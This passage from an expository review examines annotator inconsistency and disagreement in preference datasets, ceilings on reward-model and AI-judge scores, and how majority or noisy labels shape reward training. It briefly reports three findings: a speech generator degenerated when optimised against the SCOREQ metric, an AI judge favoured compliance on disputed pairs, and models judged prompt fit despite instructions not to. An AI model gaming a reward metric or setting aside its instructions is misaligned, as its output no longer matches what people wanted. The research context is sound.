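To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating some items later, rewording some, reversing the order of the responses, and checking whether a person's answers to related items are consistent. Annotators could pass all these tests and still be answering different questions, since one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. The researchers class this as a measurement problem too, and suggest finding it by comparing groups statistically or by asking annotators how they interpret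 the criteria.

They tested the idea on PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot responses. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored responses to two nearly identical prompts, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. But only 65 of the 136 cases had the same response to both prompts. In the others, the person may simply have given a better response a higher score.

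The paper also reports that a typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure appears to come from a much wider search, which found 43,933 pairs. If that search also matched only the prompts, the figure is weak evidence of how consistent annotators are.

The best evidence is a group of 44 cases in which the same person scored the same model's response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. The researchers classified these cases as follows:

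| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | The AI agreeing with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

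The 57% is a share of these inconsistent cases, not of all the labels in PRISM. The researchers acknowledge that looking only at inconsistent answers can't show how common non-attitudes are.

The proposed tests did not determine the categories either. In all 44 cases, the same item was scored twice, so the researchers had to judge from the content whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because of how they defined that category.

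Some of these cases could be slips. One annotator scored the same accurate answer to "Can you bury a geocache?" 89 one time and 15 another (a geocache is a container hidden for others to find). The researchers call this a non-attitude, but a moment's inattention would explain it equally well. They reply that annotators who pass attention checks are also inconsistent. Passing a check makes general carelessness less likely, but it does not rule out a lapse on another item.

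The second dataset, PluriHarms, tests the effect of wording. In it, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The analysis uses only seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 comparisons between one person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair. In 240 of these (35.7%), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

That figure overstates the inconsistency. In four of the seven pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. The paper's detailed results imply that about 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction they expected, such as a higher rating for a more graphic request about animal cruelty.

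The three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent are more informative. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons. The share was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the reactor prompts 100 and 0. But the average ratings for those prompts were 15 points apart, so the annotators as a group may have noticed a difference missed by the single researcher who decided which prompts were equivalent.

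Less consistent annotators also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not random noise that averages out. Part of the pattern could come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

### Asking the same person twice

Asking people the same question twice is the most direct way to measure how stable their answers are. The ten ChatGPT users who repeated their comparisons after three days preferred the same response only about two-thirds of the time, though somewhat more often when their first preference had been strong.

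*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let people answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals. But the researchers had selected pairs whose responses differed substantially, so people were not changing their minds about near-identical texts.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, compared annotators' agreement with themselves to their agreement with each other. Sixteen online workers labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, then labelled the same texts again two weeks later. The researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

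| Task | Agreement between two people | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a word such as "it" refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Two people disagreed on 33.3% of labels, and one person disagreed with their own earlier answer on 25.8%. Individual inconsistency therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the disagreement between people, and only the remaining quarter points to lasting differences between them.

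Lasting differences between people accounted for about a third of the disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another, but only about a fifth of the disagreement over offensiveness. The researchers had expected these differences to matter most for social questions such as offensiveness. The study used 50 difficult texts per task, so these shares may not apply to ordinary data.

Inconsistency within a person and disagreement between people limit a system in different ways. Suppose one annotator always prefers the longer response and another always prefers the shorter one. They never agree, and a system that gives everyone the same answer matches them only half the time on average. A system that is given the annotator's identity can match both every time.

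If two annotators instead choose by tossing separate coins, they agree 50% of the time rather than never. But no system can match either of them more than half the time on average, however much it knows about them. A personalised system can predict each annotator's answers when their disagreement is stable, but not when they haven't settled on an answer.

Researchers sometimes confuse the two. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate students compare pairs of answers in both orders. The two judgements conflicted 14.5% of the time when the answers came from six models of differing ability, and 33.2% when one model wrote them all. Feng and colleagues conclude that people struggle to keep their preferences consistent.

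However, different students judged the two orders, so these rates include both disagreement between people and any effect of the order. The study also found circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A group can produce these even if every member is consistent.

Abercrombie and colleagues propose diagnosing a labeling task by measuring both how often annotators agree with each other and how often each annotator gives the same label when shown an item again. If people agree with themselves but not with each other, they probably have different perspectives. If they agree with neither themselves nor each other, the task is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators are careless.

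*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) seems to fit the first description. Its annotators rated how similar two responses were in meaning, and agreement between them was low, with an alpha of 0.329. When they later saw some pairs again in the opposite order, no rating changed by more than one point on the five-point scale. This is a lenient test of consistency, because it counts a one-point change as stable.

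The diagnosis failed when Abercrombie and colleagues tried to validate it. Two experts labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the kappa between them ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks. Even after they discussed their differences, their labels had no significant relation to either kind of agreement. The method may still be useful for whole datasets, but we can't assume that it identifies why people disagree about a particular text.

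Few studies collect the necessary data. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how consistent annotators were with themselves.

### Should developers keep disagreements?

Pluralists argue that disagreement is information about people and that datasets should preserve it. Xu, T.y.s.s and Plank (2026), in *Position*, propose ways to build variation between annotators into preference datasets so that models reflect a wider range of values. Plank made a similar case for syntax in 2014. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how communities judge reclaimed slurs, also argues that disagreement reflects people's social position rather than noise. If 70% of annotators consider a joke harmless and the 30% it targets do not, a majority label of "harmless" removes the second group's view.

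Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some disagreements reflect real differences in values, but they want evidence that a disagreement does so before developers preserve it. Otherwise, a model could learn to represent a "minority view" that the people who expressed it would not repeat a week later.

Besides repeating questions, researchers can look for systematic disagreement by comparing groups of annotators. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared labels from several English-speaking countries. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, which was 2.62 standard deviations below the average for randomly formed groups of annotators. If the disagreements had been only random variation between individuals, the countries should have differed about as much as the random groups did. This kind of comparison doesn't require repeated questions,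 but it does require a record of who gave each label. It can't show whether any particular person's answer is stable.

An unstable answer can also contain information. Someone who would choose the shorter response seven times out of ten has a weak preference for it, which would show over enough answers. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist John Zaller's idea that people hold many considerations and answer from whichever come to mind. If so, an average over many answers may describe a person better than any one of them. Consistent answers aren't necessarily thoughtful, since an annotator who always picks the longer response without reading it would pass a repeat test.

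### Which questions have a correct label?

A correct label is easiest to defend for factual questions. Geocaching has rules about whether a container may be buried, so annotators who prefer an answer that gets this wrong are mistaken, even if they are the majority. But the facts can't determine whether an accurate 53-word answer is better than an accurate 356-word one.

Code is similar. Whether a program returns the right output for a given input doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, although a set of tests may leave out important cases. A team's style guide can settle some questions about readability, but others depend on who has to maintain the program.

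A label for tone can be correct relative to a request or a reader. If the user asked for a solemn letter of condolence, a cheerful one is wrong. Without such a request, the label can only record what a particular person prefers, and asking that person again is one way to check it. For a whole population, the accurate label may be a proportion, such as 60% preferring the shorter response.

Questions about values need more care because several different questions can look like one. In the dispute about physically disciplining a pet, an annotator might be judging which response a company's policy requires, which has a correct answer if the policy is clear. A survey could estimate what pet owners in a given country think. Whether such discipline is acceptable is a moral question that neither the policy nor the survey settles. If annotators trained on the policy agreed 95% of the time, their agreement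 would show only that the policy was easy to follow.

A single label for the "better" response often combines answers to several of these questions. If the long necklace answer contained a false claim about silver, there would be a correct label for accuracy but still none for length. An annotator who chose that answer might have missed the error, or might have noticed it but valued the detail more, and the label would be the same in both cases.

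## What is the highest score a reward model or AI judge can reach?

Two recent papers report almost the same rate of agreement between experts but set very different ceilings for their models' scores. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the 71.4% agreement between its experts as an upper bound for its model. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that travel experts comparing two itineraries agreed 71.69% of the time, and calculated a ceiling of 83.9%. Both teams scored their models against the majority vote of three experts, but neither ceiling accounts for this.

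### One person's label or a majority's

In the earlier example, 75% of annotators prefer response A, so a system that always answers A matches one of them 75% of the time. It matches a majority vote more often, because a group is less likely than one person to choose the less popular response. If a share $m$ of annotators prefers the more popular response, it wins a vote of three when all three or exactly two of them choose it. The probability of that is

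$$m^3 + 3m^2(1-m) = 3m^2 - 2m^3$$

For the 75% example, the best possible scores are:

| Label used for scoring | Best possible match |
|---|---|
| One annotator's choice | 75.0% |
| Majority of 3 | 84.4% |
| Majority of 5 | 89.6% |
| Majority of 15 | 98.3% |

The system gives the same answer in every row, so a team could raise its model's score just by collecting more votes on each test item. Scores against different kinds of label are therefore not comparable. Extra votes make no difference when annotators are evenly split, because the best possible match stays at 50%.

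The label can also come from one known person, whose tastes a system can learn. *TIGER* (2026) trained reward models on individual researchers' ratings of research ideas. For one researcher, a model trained on that person's own ratings ordered 76.6% of pairs correctly, and a model trained on a colleague's ratings ordered 74.7% correctly. For the colleague, the figures were 80.0% with their own ratings and 74.6% with the first researcher's. Models trained on ratings from three language models were less accurate for both people, at 46% to 67%. Two people are too few to show how much personal labels usually help.

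*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* also tested reward models on individual scientists' preferences. Its models for biology and social science matched 62% to 69% of those preferences, depending on the field and the question. The paper reports that the models exceeded the human agreement rate.

### Is 71.4% an upper bound?

Very different patterns of opinion could produce the 71.4% agreement on the research reports, and the highest possible score against a majority of three experts depends on the pattern.

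In one extreme case, the better report is obvious in 42.8% of pairs and the experts are evenly split on the rest. A perfect system would get all the obvious pairs and half of the others right, so the paper's upper bound of 71.4% would be correct.

At the other extreme, the experts split 82.7% to 17.3% on every pair. The more popular report would win a vote of three experts 92.1% of the time, so a system that always chose it would score 92.1%. Mixtures of easy and hard pairs give ceilings between the two extremes.

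The paper's model scored 65.68%. About 83% of its errors were unavoidable if the ceiling is 71.4%, but only about 23% were if the ceiling is 92.1%. The paper blames most of the remaining error on ambiguous pairs, which is right only if the ceiling is near the bottom of that range. The test set had only about 565 pairs, so the model's score has a margin of error of about four points.

Three votes per pair cannot show where in the range the ceiling lies, because the share of unanimous pairs follows from the agreement rate. Both extremes predict unanimity on 57.1% of pairs, close to the reported 57.8%. Five votes could tell them apart:

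| Split of five votes | Obvious pairs and even splits | Every pair equally noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 46% | 39% |
| 4–1 | 18% | 41% |
| 3–2 | 36% | 20% |

The difference in 4–1 splits is so large that two extra votes on a few hundred pairs would probably be enough.

By the same arithmetic, another expert would match the three-vote majority on this test between 71.4% and 77.5% of the time. So 71.4% is a reasonable, slightly low estimate of that expert's score, and the model probably did worse than the expert would have.

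Qu and colleagues assumed that every pair of itineraries is equally noisy. In their model, each pair has a correct answer, every expert gives it with probability $r$, and the wrong answers are equally likely. With $K$ possible answers, two experts agree at the rate

$$A = r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{K-1}$$

The travel experts could choose either itinerary or neither, so $K$ is 3, and 71.69% agreement implies that one expert would be right 83.9% of the time ($r$). Under the same assumptions, a majority of three would be right on about 96% of the pairs that had a majority, so a perfect system would score about 96% against those labels. The paper's scoring method got 60.29%, which Qu and colleagues convert to 82% of the human ceiling. Their conversion treats the labels as single experts' choices, which overstates how close the method is to its limit.

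They checked the assumption by predicting how often all three experts would agree. The prediction was 59.4% and the actual figure was 59.0%, but this is a weak test. With 71.69% agreement, the share of unanimous pairs has to be 57.5% plus half the share of pairs on which all three experts gave different answers, and such pairs were rare. Assuming instead that experts always agree on some pairs and are equally likely to choose either itinerary on the rest would have predicted 57.5%, which is also close.

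### Five designers and their own votes

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) asked ten professional designers, in two groups of five, to compare pairs of posters, logos and other designs from four image generators. They used nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. Each pair received five votes, which split 5–0 in 17.3% of cases, 4–1 in 36.1% and 3–2 in 46.6%, so two designers judging the same pair agreed 57.6% of the time on average.

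The paper gives two ceilings and describes the first, 0.741, as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. But the formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so it compares each designer with a majority that includes their own vote. In a 3–2 split, it counts three designers as matching the majority, although for each of those three, the other four designers are split 2–2.

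Five people tossing coins would score 0.688 by this formula. If we leave out each person's own vote and count a tie as half a match, the coin-tossers score 0.50, the score expected by chance, and the designers score 0.60.

The second ceiling, 0.767, assumes that a perfect system gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs. Five annotators tossing coins would split 5–0 or 4–1 on 37.5% of pairs, so some of the clear majorities are luck that no system could predict, which makes the ceiling too high. But a 3–2 majority can reflect a real preference, and a system could then get more than half of those pairs right, which would make the ceiling too low.

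The vote splits give a better estimate because they show how much agreement varies from pair to pair as well as its average. If the designers voted independently, the best possible score against the five-designer majority is between about 70% and 81%, compared with a range of 58% to 83% from the agreement rate alone. The best possible score for matching one randomly chosen designer is between about 63% and 69%, so the published "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1% is too high for that target.

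The correction also makes the paper's own model look better. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on the designers' choices. It matched the five-designer majority 61.1% of the time, which they describe as about 13 points below the single-rater ceiling. But a sixth designer would match that majority only about 62% of the time, so the model did about as well as another designer would. Its score may be slightly too high, because they tested several versions on the same validation data and reported the best one. None of the nine existing models they tested scored above 55%.

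The model still had room to improve. It matched only 65.3% of the unanimous votes, and five designers would rarely all agree by chance, so the model must have missed differences that all five could see.

### Why the emotion study splits its annotators

Inoshita's ceiling for emotion labels depended heavily on the correction for small samples. Inoshita treats three prediction targets separately: one annotator's label, the majority label, and the proportion of annotators who chose each label. A system predicting proportions can give 75% to one emotion and 25% to another instead of choosing one.

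The study also divides each text's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and one for testing. Otherwise, when a few annotators happened to agree, their agreement would raise the estimated ceiling and then appear to confirm it. For example, if opinion on an item divides 75% to 25% and three people vote, the majority's share of the votes averages 81%, which is above the true ceiling of 75% for matching one person.

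If we instead take the answer from two of the votes, breaking ties with a coin toss, and compare it with the third vote, they match 62.5% of the time on average. This estimate is too low because two votes often fail to identify the more popular label. The true ceiling lies between the two estimates, which get closer together as the number of annotators grows.

Inoshita also treats a classifier that seems to beat the ceiling by more than the margin of error as a warning that the ceiling estimate is wrong, that test labels have leaked into training, or that the ceiling and the score use different targets. This is sensible for a ceiling meant to be a mathematical limit, but it would be wrong for a rate of human agreement, which a system can legitimately exceed.

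Splitting the annotators does not make up for having only three or four of them. The estimated share of the classifier's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the correction for small samples and on whether the estimate removed annotators' random mistakes. A share cannot exceed 100%, so the highest estimates must be wrong.

### Better systems can have a lower ceiling

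The ceiling also depends on which responses people compare. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that score the quality of computer-generated speech. Like reward models, these programs should give a higher score to the clip that people prefer. The paper's "human ceiling" was 0.887 for older systems with audible defects and 0.764 for four modern commercial ones, whose clean clips give listeners fewer clear differences to agree on.

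Even 0.764 is too high as a maximum score for the test used on the programs. It is the share of listeners who sided with the majority on pairs with a clear majority, but the researchers scored the programs on all pairs with a winner. Choosing pairs with lopsided votes makes agreement look higher, even if the votes are random. Each commercial pair had 15 votes. If a clear majority meant at least 11 of them, for example, listeners tossing coins would score 0.758.

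Asonitis and colleagues also used a stricter measure, dividing the 15 listeners for each pair into random halves and comparing the two majorities. The halves chose the same clip only 53% of the time, compared with 81% for the older systems. If we treat each half as a single annotator, the two-way formula gives an upper limit of between 53% and 62% for matching one half's majority. The limit for matching the majority of all 15 could be as high as about 67%.

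The best single program scored 52.8% on the commercial speech, while always choosing the longer clip scored 52.4%. Much of the large gap between the best program's score and 76.4% may be impossible to close. The programs could still detect defects, and chose a clean clip over a copy with added noise at least 98% of the time.

On the older speech, three programs scored above the supposed ceiling of 88.7%. The best, SCOREQ, scored 90.9%. This is possible because 88.7% is how often a single listener matches the majority, and a program can predict the majority better than a single listener does.

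SCOREQ scored high but was still an unsafe training target. When the researchers trained a speech generator to maximise the score SCOREQ gave its output, the output degenerated. In listeners' comparisons, the original generator earned a rating of 2098 and the retrained one 1675, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players.

### Average ratings and the square-root rule

Some teams score an AI judge by how closely its scores correlate with people's average ratings. The highest correlation the judge can reach then depends on the reliability of those averages, which is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between items rather than from who happened to rate them.

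Let $T$ be the average rating an item would get from the whole population of raters, and let $E$ be the error from asking only a few of them. The observed average is $T + E$. If the errors are unrelated to $T$, the reliability is

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

A perfect system would output $T$ itself. Its correlation with the observed averages would be

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}} = \sqrt{R}$$

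The ceiling is therefore the square root of the reliability. Averaging $k$ independent ratings divides the error variance by $k$, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of an average, where $R_1$ is the reliability of one rating:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, provide a worked case. They asked people in the English town of Huddersfield to look at street photographs and rate from 1 to 5 how safe they would feel there. The study collected 3,669 ratings of 494 images, or about 7.4 per image, and estimated the reliability of one rating at 0.138. The reliability of an average is then

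$$R_{7.4} = \frac{7.4 \times 0.138}{1 + 6.4 \times 0.138} \approx 0.54$$

and the ceiling is the square root of that, or about 0.74. The same formula shows how the ceiling rises with more ratings:

| Ratings per image | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.87 |

Two people's individual ratings would correlate at only 0.138, so a system's scores could in principle correlate far more strongly with the average rating than the raters' scores do with each other.

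The reliability estimate came from randomly dividing each image's raters into two halves and correlating the halves' average ratings. The correlation was 0.356, which the Spearman–Brown formula with $k = 2$ converts to a reliability of 0.525 for the full set. The paper gives the square root of 0.525 as 0.737, but it is 0.725. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. For instance, 16 images had about 64 ratings each and most of the others had about five, so 7.4 does not describe a typical image.

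Parkinson and colleagues' classifier reached a correlation of 0.262, a little over a third of the ceiling. A second version that was 44% better on a benchmark of 49 images reached only 0.250 on the Huddersfield photographs. They suggest that a shared external constraint may have limited both versions. Disagreement between raters can't be that constraint, because it would allow a correlation of over 0.7. Their other explanation is more convincing. Both versions learned from the 49 benchmark images, which came from another country and a different kind of camera.

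More ratings bring the average closer to the raters' opinion but do not correct a bias the raters share. A ceiling of 0.87 on perceived safety therefore does not measure how well a system could predict crime.

### Judging AI safety proposals

An unrelated benchmark, also called *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tests whether AI judges can match experts on a question with no agreed answer. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each group of proposals, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores.

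The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That one researcher's preference is treated as the correct answer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

The human figure was hard to estimate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. But two researchers had rated each proposal without discussing it with the person who gave the label. Baig and colleagues picked one of those two scores at random for each proposal and counted the proposal with the higher score as the human choice. After excluding ties, they had a human choice for 85 of the 92 pairs.

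The two scores could come from different people, one stricter than the other, so the method probably understates agreement slightly. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The 77% and 83% figures estimate how well another expert would do, not the highest possible score. A system that predicted the researchers' shared view could do better than any one of them. The two-way formula can't give an upper limit here because it assumes that all the labels are equally noisy. The benchmark's labels come from researchers who were confident, but the scores used for comparison did not require confidence.

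The gap between 60% and 77% is probably real, although each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. At least part of the gap seems to come from a bias that developers could correct. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it scored only about 25% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. Random disagreement among researchers would move a model's score towards 50% rather than far below it.

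The instructions told the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models often did anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

Baig and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

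## What do disputed labels do to a model trained on them?

Disputed labels in a test set limit the score a model can get. In training data they can change what the model learns, and the damage depends on whether annotators' errors follow a pattern. Random errors partly cancel out as the amount of data grows, but if annotators tend to make the same error in the same circumstances, the model learns that error more reliably from more data.

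Suppose a model looks at the labels on many similar pairs of responses and learns whichever answer is more common. For some pairs, each label has a 70% chance of being right. For others, the better response is the shorter one, but length impresses annotators, so each label has only a 40% chance of being right. The chance that the model learns the right answer is then:

| Similar pairs in the training data | Labels right 70% of the time | Labels right 40% of the time |
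|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% |

### Why the pattern matters more than the amount

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta argued that for this reason no kappa threshold, such as 0.8, can guarantee that data are fit for training. They couldn't test the argument on real data because nobody knows the true labels, so they ran a simulation. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five true labels, and then corrupted the labels to imitate a fallible annotator. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items with their corrupted labels and scored it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels, as in a normal test, and once against the true ones.

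When the errors were random, the network was more accurate than its test score, because some of its correct answers counted as wrong. It could learn despite random errors, even when kappa was very low.

When the simulated annotator overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels had the same flaw, so when kappa was low enough, the test score was higher than the true accuracy. This inflation appeared only below a kappa of about 0.55 if the feature predicted the true label very well. It appeared at kappas researchers usually tolerate if the feature was a moderate or strong predictor, and it could appear even above 0.8 if the feature was a weak one.

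Reidsma and Carletta give the example of "yeah", which can express agreement or merely show that someone is listening. If an annotator marks every "yeah" as agreement, a model can learn that rule and match all of the annotator's labels for the word, including the wrong ones.

The simulation makes random errors look easier to overcome than they may be in practice. Its one feature had only five values, so the training data had about 400 examples of each. Pairs of chatbot responses rarely resemble one another that closely, and a large model can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones.

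Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's labels predict the other's. If they do, the disagreement has a pattern that a model could learn. This test doesn't work for a choice between two responses, because when two annotators disagree, one's choice always determines the other's. A developer could instead check whether one annotator usually chose the longer response.

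### Penalising some mistakes less

If annotators often confuse two labels, a training program can penalise a model less for confusing them. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard tried this on Twitter posts in *Learning part-of-speech taggers with inter-annotator agreement loss* (2014). Two annotators tagged 500 posts without guidelines and agreed on 88% of the tags. The researchers used the disagreements to estimate how likely annotators were to confuse each pair of tags, such as prepositions and particles.

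They then trained a tagger on other posts. A tagger of this kind guesses a tag, and if the guess doesn't match the label, the program adjusts the tagger's weights in favour of the label. The new method multiplies each adjustment by

$$\gamma = 1 - P(\text{annotators confuse the two tags})$$

If the probability of confusion is 10%, the adjustment is 90% of its usual size. The tagger therefore learns less from mistakes that people also make.

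All three variants of the training method improved accuracy on all three test sets, but only by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. On the team's own test set of 3,064 tokens, the largest gain was 0.6 points, or about 18 tokens. A simpler version, based only on how well annotators agreed on the correct tag, did much worse than ordinary training on some of the data.

*Learning to parse with IAA-weighted loss* (Martínez Alonso, Plank and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to parsers for six languages. The best result was a 6.4% reduction in errors for Norwegian, using disagreements about whether a word's head was to its left or right. The same version increased errors by 2% for Catalan, for which only 63 sentences had two annotations. When the Norwegian confusion rates were shuffled, errors rose slightly, so the benefit depended on knowing which cases annotators found difficult. But in that comparison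 the paper gives the benefit of the unshuffled rates as 2.4%, without explaining the difference from 6.4%.

The method suits cases in which both labels are defensible. If annotators confuse two labels through carelessness, the method weakens the model's training on a distinction that the guidelines may settle clearly. It also can't work in the same form for preference labels. With only two labels, A and B, there is a single confusion rate, which would shrink every adjustment equally, but developers need to know which pairs of responses divide people.

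### A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between a reward model's scores for responses A and B into the probability $p$ that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the scores to minimise a penalty. If the dataset records only that A won the vote, the penalty is $-\ln p$. If it records every vote, and a share $v$ of annotators chose A, the average penalty is

$$-\left[v \ln p + (1-v)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

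The slope of the penalty determines how strongly training pushes the two scores apart. It is $1-p$ when the dataset records only the winner and $v-p$ when it records every vote:

| Vote | What the dataset records | Push when *p* is 50% | Push when *p* is 60% | Where *p* settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | Winner only | 0.5 | 0.4 | Rises towards 100% |
| 3–2 | All five votes | 0.1 | 0 | 60% |
| 5–0 | Either | 0.5 | 0.4 | Rises towards 100% |

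If the training data records only the winner of each vote, a 3–2 vote has the same effect as a 5–0 vote. A reward model also learns from similar pairs on which the vote went the other way, which limits the gap between the scores it gives the two responses. But majority votes still exaggerate the preference. If 60% of people prefer the brief response in many similar pairs, and five people vote on each pair, the brief response wins on 68% of the pairs, and the model learns a 68% preference instead of 60%. With one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair, it would learn the correct 60%, given enough pairs.

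Even with every vote recorded, the Bradley–Terry formula can't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. It gives 50% both when no annotator cares which response wins and when half strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other.

### Can models tell which pairs people dispute?

Zhang and colleagues, who drew up the list of ten causes of disagreement, also tested whether reward models recognise disputed pairs. They trained one reward model on the majority labels in MultiPref and another on every annotator's label, then measured how confident each was in the response it preferred. They also recorded how often an AI judge, which was allowed to call a tie, named a winner:

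| Test pairs | Confidence, trained on majority labels | Confidence, trained on every label | AI judge named a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 73.1% |
| Annotators disagreed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 73.8% |
| Some strongly preferred each response | 82.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 42.6% |

The reward models were as confident about disputed pairs as about agreed ones. Training on every label lowered their confidence overall, but not specifically on disputed pairs. On the HelpSteer2 data, however, the models were three or four points less confident when annotators disagreed, and the AI judge named a winner less often (57.3% vs. 64.6%). For the AI judge, this difference mostly disappeared when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

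Picking a winner in a disputed pair can be reasonable, because the more popular response is the best guess for what a new person would choose. But the model's confidence doesn't show whether people disagreed about the pair, so a developer who trains a chatbot on these scores will push it towards the majority's taste just as hard as towards an answer that everyone prefers.

The AI judge also favoured particular policies, such as complying with requests over refusing them. On disputed pairs in which one response complied and the other refused, it preferred the compliant response 68.4% of the time and the refusal 18.4% of the time.

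Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked at existing reward models and AI judges, using far more ratings per response. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time", and correlated the average ratings with the models' scores. They then repeated the calculation on the responses that people disagreed about most. The results for the 60 most disputed responses depend on how one measures disagreement:

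| Responses included | Reward models | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| 60 with the most evenly spread ratings (entropy) | 0.175 | 0.276 |
| 60 on which two raters most often differed | 0.129 | 0.216 |
| 60 with the most raters outside the most common rating | 0.322 | 0.281 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models match people less well where people disagree, however they select the disputed responses. But by the last measure, the reward models did almost as well on disputed responses as on the full set. A correlation from 60 responses also has a margin of error of about 0.25, so several of the differences could be noise.

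The correlation would probably fall somewhat even if the models judged disputed responses as well as undisputed ones. A response can average near 1 or 5 only if most raters agree, so the averages of disputed responses are closer together and harder to rank. They are also less precise, because the individual ratings vary more. The study supports caution about scores for disputed responses, but it can't show how much of the drop in correlation comes from the models' training.

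### Predicting the range of opinion

One remedy is to train a reward model to predict how opinions vary as well as which response is better on average. Zhang and colleagues built a model that gives each response a mean score and a variance, and treats the difference between two responses' scores as normally distributed. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training fits these predictions to the annotators' votes.

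Such a model can distinguish responses that most people find about equally good from responses that people disagree about. If the average gap is zero and the standard deviation is 0.4, it predicts that 79% of people will call the two responses a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split evenly between the two responses.

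The test of how well a model detects disputes was how often it ranked a disputed pair as more contentious than an agreed one. Guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, while the mean-and-variance model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicts the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These are real improvements, but even the best model ranked the two pairs wrongly about 35% of the time. The mean-and-variance model predicted individual annotators' choices as well as an ordinary one did, at 66.4% compared with 66.3% on MultiPref.

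This remedy assumes that disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. If 30% of annotators miss a factual error, the model will learn to treat the false answer as a minority preference. Someone who uses the predictions to respect a range of views could then count the error as one of them.

### Giving reliable annotators more weight

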